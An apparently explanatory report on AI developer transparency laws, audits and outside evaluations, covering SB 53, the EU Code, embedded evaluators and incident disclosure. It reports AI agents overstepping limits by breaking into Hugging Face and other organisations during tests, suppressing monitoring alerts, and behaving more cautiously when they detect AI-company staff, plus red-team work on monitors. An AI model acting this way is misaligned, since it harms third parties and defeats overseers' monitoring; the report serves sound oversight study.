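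| Processes to describe | Safety framework; report on each new model | Safety framework | Under the Code, a safety framework and a report on each model |
| Outcomes to report | "Critical safety incidents", within 15 days | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Who sees it | The public sees frameworks and model reports; the state sees incident reports | The public sees frameworks; the state sees incident reports | Mainly the EU's AI Office |
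| Who verifies it | No routine outside check | No compulsory audit, but a state office oversees developers | Outside evaluators in many cases; the AI Office can test models |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

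California's threshold is 10^26 (100 trillion trillion) arithmetic operations, counting those used for later fine-tuning. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so a model can fall under the European rules but not California's.

### Safety frameworks and reports on new models

SB 53 is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Shortly after the governor signed it, the law firm DLA Piper predicted that it would be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States (*California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025).

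California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires each large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of models that only its own staff use.

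The developer decides what to put under each heading. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". For example, a developer must describe its approach to having outsiders assess its models, but it could apparently comply by explaining that it rarely does so.

Responsible Care gave chemical companies similar freedom and in practice didn't penalize them, but California's attorney general can sue a large AI developer for breaking its own framework. The risk of being sued gives developers a reason to avoid specific promises. Suppose one developer promises that three outside teams will each test every new model for two weeks, and another promises "appropriate external testing". If both hire one team for four days, only the first has clearly broken the law. A developer can also weaken its framework, as long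 as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with yearly revenue of $500 million takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. The bad publicity from losing a case might well hurt it more than the fine.

When a developer releases a new model, it must also publish a *transparency report*. Smaller frontier developers only have to give basic facts such as the model's release date and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

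These results are more informative than a policy, but they do not measure safety outcomes. A report might include how often a model broke into simulated networks, but not whether anyone has used the model to break into a real one.

A developer must publish a report only once it makes a model available to outsiders for something other than development or evaluation. For models in internal use, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets itself. The public can't obtain these summaries under the state's public records law, so the internal deployments that worry Charnock and colleagues remain largely out of public view.

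SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and details that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years, which would let an investigator compare it with the redacted one. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

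In Europe, regulators see much more than the public does. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, secure their models and report serious incidents. The safety chapter of the Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. A company that signs the Code sends the AI Office its safety framework and a report on each model, but publishes summaries only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

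Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and find another way to show that it does. Fines under the Act can be much larger than California's. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

### Which incidents count?

Incident reports are the closest these laws come to making developers disclose outcomes. SB 53 defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

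A developer must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" under SB 53:

- Someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

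Only the last includes near misses. It excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, which is sensible because developers might otherwise avoid such tests. But other near misses can be just as informative. The EU's Code handles some of them differently:

| Invented event | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Spies copy a model's weights, and nobody gets hurt | No report | Report within 5 days |
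| A model under the developer's control escapes a test and breaks into another company, and nobody gets hurt | Report only if the model also deceived its developer in a way that shows a greater catastrophic risk | Report within 5 days if the breach is serious |
| A developer loses control of a model, and someone dies | Report within 15 days | Report within 10 days |

The second event resembles OpenAI's Hugging Face incident of July 2026. The European duty may be less clear for a model still in testing, because the Act mainly concerns models on the European market. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* reports that Newsom has asked for advice on widening California's definition to include "loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack". The request suggests that his officials doubted whether the existing definition was wide enough.

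SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A developer that monitors its models badly may therefore have fewer incidents to report than a careful one, just as employers that leave injuries out of their logs report fewer injuries. SB 53 partly addresses this by also letting members of the public report incidents.

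Incident reports are also exempt from the public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with anonymous statewide totals. Customers and investors can't tell from these totals which company had the incidents, as they can from the mine-safety disclosures.

The state's total could also be close to zero in a bad year. A press release from Newsom's office, which Random Lengths News published as *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), mentions "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped from tests and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. If nobody was hurt, very few of these would have to be counted.

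### Trust but verify

SB 53's supporters describe its approach as "trust but verify". The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning. AI changes so quickly that rules written too early may be useless, but waiting leaves people exposed to serious dangers. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own precautions but requires them to disclose the evidence. Public bodies then check the companies' claims, and lawmakers can use what they learn to write better rules.

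SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying their claims. The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports that developers submit, but it has no duty to visit a developer or test a model. The law protects whistleblowers, who may be the most likely people to expose a false claim. In terms of the earlier formula for auditors, SB 53 does more to increase what a developer loses if caught (L) than to increase the chance of being caught (p).

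Singer and colleagues accept that California needs stronger outside assessment and fuller information about serious incidents. They say officials still have to decide, among other things, which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how to sort incident reports by urgency. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. The training threshold may need frequent updates because developers could find ways to build dangerous models with less computing power.

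Several people who worked on the Carnegie report have since moved to other organisations: Michael Chen to the Office of Emergency Services, Tino Cuéllar to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, one of the report's advisers, to OpenAI. They know the subject well, but their employers have a stake in these choices because they will have to enforce or comply with the law.

The EU has stronger powers to check. Companies that sign the Code generally have to let qualified outside evaluators test their models. They can skip this if a model is at least as safe as one that has already passed an assessment, or if they search for a suitable evaluator and can't find one. The AI Office can also demand documents and test a model itself or appoint experts to test it. These powers are the closest equivalent to the re-checks in Gujarat, although the AI Office doesn't have to re-check a random sample.

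Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits every year from 2028. Carnegie's researchers count Illinois and New York among the states that have followed California's example. Yearly audits would fill the most obvious gap in California's SB 53, but they would achieve less if auditors only checked developers against frameworks the developers wrote themselves.

Other American schemes are less advanced. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill on licensed verifiers, will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027. Connecticut's pilot could show, before a state depends on such verifiers, whether they can do the work.

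The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 covers more of the leading companies but is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it isn't legally enforceable.

A future federal law could also change which incident reports California receives. SB 53 lets the state accept compliance with federal incident rules that are at least as strict as its own, even if those rules don't require developers to report to California.

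### California's rules for AI auditors

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that regulate AI auditors. AB 1405 creates a public register of them, and SB 813 lets the state recognise some as independent verification organisations. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who helped write the legislation, said that industry can't "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. But neither law requires developers to have an audit.

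AB 1405 covers audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An earlier version of SB 813 defined an audit as a check on whether an AI system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. California's legislators therefore moved the focus from the AI system to how the company manages it, which is also the focus of ISO/IEC 42001.

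According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an audit report must include:

- the scope and aims of the audit
- the results and the evidence for them
- measures that would correct each fault, where appropriate
- whether the company followed its own safety standards, as far as these are within the scope
- the limits of the audit, including anything the auditor didn't assess and any gaps in evidence or access
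- a signed statement that the audit followed the law

The report's section on limits could be especially useful. If an auditor saw only the documents for a finished product and not the records of how the company tested the model, the auditor would have to state that in the report. Outsiders often can't tell this from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. However, AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report only to the company, so outsiders may still not find out.

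AB 1405 calls for auditors to suggest solutions, which ISO's rules forbid certifiers from doing. A company may fix its problems sooner if the auditor explains how, but an auditor who returns the next year may have to judge measures they recommended. The law bars auditors from assessing anything they materially designed or implemented for the client, but it is unclear whether ordinary advice in a report would count.

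Auditors must also avoid financial or business ties that would impair their independence, although they may accept reasonable payment from the company. Nobody who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months may work on an audit. Auditors may not seek a job there until the audit is over. An earlier version of the bill would have made them wait another 12 months.

Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the state, which can remove the auditor from the register or refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's own rules instead of many of these.

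Recognition under SB 813 is an additional, voluntary step. To be recognised, an auditor must show that it can assess the risks of an AI system, has enough technical experts and manages its conflicts of interest. Its fee can't depend on the result, though a developer can switch to another auditor after a bad report. Once recognised, the auditor reports each year on its methods and changes in its funding. The state can suspend or end recognition for reasons including misleading audit reports and poor cybersecurity.

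The bill's sponsors originally offered developers a much larger reward for certification. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show how it shrank. Suppose criminals use a certified model to attack a hospital, and the hospital sues the developer:

| Version of SB 813 | What certification or an audit would do for the developer |
|---|---|
| Early | Provide a defence against liability |
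| Later | Make the court presume that the developer took reasonable care, unless the hospital proved otherwise |
| Enacted | Give the court one relevant fact to consider |

The change makes developers less likely to seek out lenient auditors to protect themselves from lawsuits, but it also gives them less reason to pay for an audit at all. The law firm's guide on Mondaq to the new laws nevertheless advises developers to consider a voluntary audit because it might help them in court. The guide adds that earlier audits, including those under ISO/IEC 42001, may count towards the new requirements if they cover the same subjects.

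### The executive order and the November proposals

On 18 September, nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued an executive order to speed up their implementation. The state now has until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for recognising verification organisations, and until 1 December 2027 to do key work on the auditor register, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. The ban on unregistered auditors still starts on 1 January 2029.

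The order also asked officials and experts to consider whether California should place auditors inside AI laboratories, have outsiders verify developers' frameworks and risk reports, and require an emergency shutdown mechanism, or "kill switch". CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* reports that the order did not itself require a kill switch.

Newsom released the recommendations on 18 November. Four experts advised on them, including Gillian Hadfield, who developed the idea of regulatory markets. The recommendations would make much of California's voluntary system compulsory. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the state would set safety standards, require independent testing and license the organisations that do it. Officials could order a dangerous model to be shut down if its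 developer refused to act. Developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical incidents, and would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research.

The experts also suggest that officials consider assigning evaluations to auditors, as Gujarat does, so that developers no longer choose who checks them. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories.

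These proposals would help verification more than public disclosure. The wider incident reports would go to government agencies, so outsiders would still struggle to compare developers. The proposals also need legislation, which lawmakers could introduce from 7 December 2026. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with lawmakers on incident reporting and shutdown powers.

### The lawsuit against OpenAI

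On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company failed to secure and monitor its tests of powerful models. Bonta argues that this failure created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He also alleges that OpenAI misled people about its safety. He wants the court to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them, Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports.

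The allegations are unproven. OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. The company pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack, and to its stronger safeguards.

CBS News, Associated Press and the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* don't mention SB 53 among the grounds for the suit, even though it bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk and makes large developers follow their own frameworks. One possible reason is that the older laws offer more. SB 53 provides for fines of up to $1 million per violation, while Bonta is asking a court to change how OpenAI operates. A nuisance claim can also concern the danger itself, whereas a claim under SB 53 would have to identify a duty the company broke, such as a promise in its framework.

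Bonta supports his case partly with information that OpenAI published. In October, for example, the company reported that AI agents in use on its own systems had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. Disclosure is supposed to work this way, with someone who has the power to act reading the information and acting on it. But the case also shows other developers that what they disclose can be used against them, since Bonta would have had less to quote if OpenAI had kept quiet about the agents.

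Developers also take a risk when they withhold information. Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September, and his office complains that the company hasn't answered its detailed questions. SB 53 keeps incident reports out of public records, but unlike NASA's scheme, which protects many pilots, it doesn't shield developers from penalties when they report their own mistakes.

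## What have outside assessments changed at AI developers?

Few laws yet require AI developers to give outsiders access, so assessors have mostly seen what developers agreed to show them. OpenAI says it has supported independent pre-release tests of its models since GPT-4, released in 2023. Some assessors have since done more than test models, and in the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began arranging for outsiders to work inside their companies.

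### From public documents to internal systems

What an assessor can find out depends on what the developer lets them see.

| What the assessor sees | What the assessor can check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Whether the company has a policy, and what the policy covers | Ratings of safety frameworks |
| The model | What the model can do and how it behaves under test | METR's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 before its release |
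| Unpublished reports and data | Whether the evidence supports the company's conclusions | METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports |
| Staff, training records and internal systems | How the company works in practice | METR's 11-week study of AI research at Anthropic |

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to monitor the AI agents its own staff use. Anyone can read the promise. An outsider with access to the model can test how often the agents misbehave, and one with access to the monitoring records can count the alerts they set off. But an outsider might have to talk to an engineer to learn that nobody looks at the alerts at weekends.

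Evaluators often get limited time, information and access to models, which makes their results less reliable, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). METR had better access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Four companies let it examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically instead of waiting for new products, so it could cover models that are never released to the public.

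Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for how much confidence an audit deserves. At Level 1, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly draw conclusions about one system. At Level 2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and examine risks across the whole company. At Level 4, they could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 for frontier AI in general and Level 2 soon for the leading companies. They think Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible.

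In a *compliance review*, which is narrower, an outsider checks whether a developer has followed its own safety framework, for example by comparing the tests it promised with the tests it ran. A basic review might involve reading documents once a year and reporting privately to the company. A more thorough one could include staff interviews, take place before major releases and end with a public summary. Both could find commitments the developer hasn't kept, but they wouldn't fix a framework whose commitments are too weak.

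Reviews also require staff to find records and answer questions, and they may delay a release. A bad verdict could damage the company's reputation, which gives it a reason not to commission a review.

Each person given access is another potential source of leaks. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, consulted 39 experts about the security risks of each type of access. Attackers also target evaluators. METR's *Updates* describes two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that METR used for public models, and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information. Developers therefore have a legitimate reason to limit access, although they could also use security as an excuse.

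### Ratings of published documents

Ratings are an easy form of assessment because they require little cooperation from the companies. In July 2025, the French nonprofit SaferAI rated developers' safety frameworks on 65 criteria. A company scored 0% on a criterion if its framework didn't mention the topic and 100% if its measures were exemplary. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at only 35%.

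Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reports that Meta overtook Google DeepMind in risk management ratings, after receiving half DeepMind's score in October 2024. Meta published its first safety framework between the two ratings. It may also have become safer, but a company can raise its score just by writing down what it already does. DeepMind complained that the ratings left out some of its safety work.

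The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, uses broader evidence for its AI Safety Index, including a survey of the companies. In the 2025 survey, OpenAI listed METR, Apollo Research and two government institutes among the outside testers of its o3 model (Future of Life Institute, 2025). A survey can uncover practices that a company hasn't published, but the company writes the answers. The best grade in both 2025 editions of the index was C+.

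The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how much AI developers disclose. The average company scored about 40 out of 100 in the December 2025 edition, down from 58 in 2024. The researchers had changed the questions and added new companies, so the drop doesn't show that the same companies became much more secretive. IBM scored highest, at 95, but it doesn't train the most capable models, so its score is little help in judging catastrophic risks.

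Anthropic and OpenAI did better than most in the SaferAI and Future of Life Institute ratings, yet models under test at both companies broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. The ratings may still be useful. The two companies may run more dangerous tests because their models are more capable. They may also be better at noticing incidents and more willing to admit them, just as unionised mines report more minor injuries. There are too few developers to separate these explanations statistically.

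The scores are therefore better evidence of what companies have written than of how safely they behave. Better documents still have some value, because auditors and courts can hold a company only to promises it has made.

### Do companies act on the findings?

The broadest evidence comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a Belfer Center study published on 18 November 2026 by Stephen Casper and three co-authors. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, containing 1,120 distinct findings.

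Casper and his co-authors kept the 211 findings that reported a bad result for an identifiable model or developer and a possible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. The researchers then looked for a public response to each one. A response counted only if the company described a specific measure proportionate to the risk, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and said explicitly that it was responding to the finding.

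They found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%.

The study counts a quiet fix as no response, so companies may have fixed some of the 86% of findings it lists as unanswered. If they had privately fixed half of those 154 problems, they would have dealt with 57% of the findings instead of 14%. The study could also overstate the evaluators' influence in some of the other 25 cases, since a company's own testers might have found and fixed the same problem anyway.

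Even so, an outsider usually can't tell whether a company has fixed a reported danger. The researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, with binding action in only one case. They recommend formal procedures for responding to findings and checking the fixes, like those in the food, drug, energy, transport and finance industries. Casper also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* and has long argued for deeper outside scrutiny, but his recommendation follows from the results.

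Some assessments clearly led to changes. In 2025 CAISI, the US government's AI standards centre, found two new security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. Under some conditions, an attacker could have taken control of the session and impersonated the user on other websites. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) presents this as an example of outside testing leading to security improvements.

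METR has also tested the systems that developers use to monitor their own AI agents. In March 2026 it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system and found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported a similar result at OpenAI, where a METR employee and one from Redwood Research had also spent three weeks. An assessment based only on public information would have been very unlikely to find these weaknesses, though finding them doesn't prove that the companies fixed them.

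It is harder for an outsider to change a company's judgement about how dangerous its models are than to get a vulnerability fixed, because a vulnerability usually has a recognisable remedy. Anthropic publishes reports on the risks its models pose and has invited METR to review some of them. One report covered the risk that a model might sabotage people's work. METR (2026) reviewed both the version Anthropic published in February and a revised version it sent METR in March, and expected Anthropic to update the public version accordingly. The review process may therefore have improved the report, though this doesn't necessarily make the model safer.

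In another review in May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risk from AI that speeds up AI research. METR criticised, among other things, the size and wording of a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence. Anthropic's next report, in August, still rated the risk as low. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic seemed less confident in that rating because its models now did too well on its best tests for the results to be informative.

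METR then had more direct access to the evidence than before, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff from 12 August to 29 October. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself.

Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's Ajeya Cotra thought this meant Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety framework. A compliance review could help settle this kind of question, because the reviewer would have to decide whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold and, if so, whether it had taken the steps it promised. As of early November, Anthropic was preparing its own analysis of where it stood against the framework.

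### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI discovered that its own agents were probably responsible, so OpenAI had little chance of keeping the incident quiet.

On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report on the incident. METR published a separate investigation by two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave the investigators two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in total. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later wrote that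 the agents' work was often wrong or overconfident. The investigation therefore gave outsiders a second account of the incident but did not fully verify OpenAI's.

Several of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and its later *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes how the company prepared its next model.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
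| 20 July | OpenAI traces the attack to its own agents and starts to contain them |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its models for release |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |
| 28 August | OpenAI ends the hold on its largest planned training run |
| 12 September | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promises to let outside evaluators work inside the company |
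| 16 November | OpenAI announces agreements with four assessors |

OpenAI would almost certainly have contained the agents without any publicity, since it couldn't leave them free to attack other companies. It announced the pause before the two reports came out, so their publication can't have caused it. But the attack had been public for a month by then, and OpenAI knew it would have to explain itself.

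Publicity seems more likely to have influenced Altman's promise. The outside evaluators were meant to reassure people beyond the company, who wouldn't have needed reassurance if they had never heard of the attack. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had just made a similar promise, and OpenAI later said its programme also supported its commitments under the White House Accord. We can't tell how much each of these contributed.

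On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests going back to April. These breaches didn't involve Hugging Face, but news of the attack there may have prompted Anthropic to look for them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says that OpenAI's revelations led to many similar admissions. OSHA's press releases about fines also changed behaviour at workplaces that hadn't been fined. The only evidence for a link in Anthropic's case is the timing, and Anthropic might have found and reported its breaches anyway.

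After an incident, Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its own *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). An incident can therefore reduce outside testing, at least for a while. The halt may have been sensible, because evaluators can also create risks. ITPro reports that misconfigurations by Irregular, an outside testing firm, led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

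Anthropic also disclosed a less dramatic failure in its August risk report. For eleven months, it had not noticed a gap in the classifiers (automatic filters) that guard against misuse of its models for known chemical and biological weapons. No law required Anthropic to publish this much detail, and outsiders might never have found the gap. Even when nobody has been hurt, publishing such failures shows other developers what to check for.

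The most expensive safety decision of this period may have come from internal testing. In September OpenAI shelved the planned release of its next Astra model because the company's own tests showed that the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of its tasks. Public attention may have made the company more cautious about the result.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams, and to let them publish their findings. Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Evaluators who work alongside staff in this way are called *embedded evaluators*.

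Anthropic first chose Accenture, a consulting company, whose specialist AI business Faculty leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. In October Anthropic also gave a six-person METR team employee-level access, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic has therefore begun to do what it promised, though its 11-week study with METR doesn't count towards the pledge. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the study started earlier and was separate, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

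OpenAI's programme divides the work among four organisations:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, then two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities within the access OpenAI agrees to |
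| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's tests of whether models behave as intended | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

OpenAI has also reached a preliminary agreement with METR on another test of its monitoring. OpenAI's assessors will have much more access than people who can only use the finished product. METR, for example, will be able to examine versions of a model saved at different points in training, which could help it work out when an unwanted behavior began.

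But researchers who spoke to NPR thought OpenAI had offered far less than Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that the assessors have narrow assignments, and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them.

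OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. A narrow assignment has some advantages, since six people with four months can't examine everything. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, says that an auditor with a million documents may get no further than one with none. But he says that auditors primarily need access to people.

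OpenAI's dismissal of three employees in October has made assessors' access to staff a more sensitive issue. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on confidential information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe it dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Korbak had been the technical contact for two evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, other employees may now be less willing to approach an assessor.

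### Money, redactions and staff

METR doesn't accept payment for its assessments. It is funded by donations, and raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. But Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that AI companies give METR free use of their models. METR also needs their permission to study their internal data. An evaluator that publishes an embarrassing report may lose this access, so in the earlier formula for auditors, R would be the value of future access instead of future fees.

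Accenture has more obvious conflicts of interest. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since their partnership began in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Studies of supply chains support this concern, finding that auditors are more lenient with clients who might buy other services. Anthropic says it is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would fund their own work.

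Goodfire's position is also unusual. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work. Helping OpenAI's researchers find faults could still make the models safer, but it gives the public less of an independent check.

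Permission to publish is only useful if the published report contains enough evidence. Amodei said that Anthropic could redact sensitive or proprietary information but not a finding it merely disliked. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic removed from METR's November report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement more than METR would like. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that revealing the causes of the acceleration would help other developers speed up too. That concern is reasonable, but it is hard for outsiders to assess because they can't see what Anthropic removed.

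Apollo's agreement with OpenAI partly addresses this problem. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend. Apollo can publish this if OpenAI formally confirms it or if Apollo finds independent proof, such as in the system's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers would at least know that information was missing, even if they did not learn what had happened.

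There are also few evaluators to do this work. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. Developers had done 68% of the evaluations in-house. The same few outside organisations appeared repeatedly, and some had funding from developers whose models they helped to evaluate. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that six people can't audit a frontier developer, and expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team.

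Larger teams would have to guard against getting too friendly with the people they assess. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards told Krywko that placing auditors among a company's employees invites "cultural capture".

In August 2026 researchers at Transluce reported that models behave somewhat differently depending on whom they think they are talking to. The average effect was small, but models gave more cautious answers to people who appeared to work for AI companies. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones do not, which makes the problem harder to detect. An embedded evaluator could therefore have the same access as an employee and still see better behaviour than an ordinary user would.

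## What safety results could an AI developer report?

The mines and water suppliers that improved under disclosure rules had injuries or violations to count every year. The worst harms people fear from AI, such as a model helping someone start an epidemic, have not happened. Careful and careless developers could therefore both truthfully report zero catastrophes each year.

### What a clean record can rule out

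Suppose testers give an AI agent 300 chances to do something dangerous, and it never does. If the trials are independent and the agent has probability p of doing it in each one, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. With p at 1%, 300 clean trials would happen about 5% of the time, because 0.99^300 ≈ 0.05. The testers can therefore rule out rates above 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower rates.

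Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a shortcut known as the *rule of three*:

highest rate that n clean trials leave open ≈ 3/n.

If a developer tested a model in a million conversations and found none dangerous, the true rate could still be as high as three per million. If the model then had a billion conversations a year, up to 3,000 of them could be dangerous.

The records of whole companies are much shorter. If five developers each operate for three years without a catastrophe, their combined record is 15 company-years, which is enough to rule out only rates above about 18% a year for each developer. (The shortcut gives 20%, but it is rough when n is small.) At 18%, the five developers together would cause nearly one catastrophe a year. The true risk may be far lower, but 15 company-years are too few to show that.

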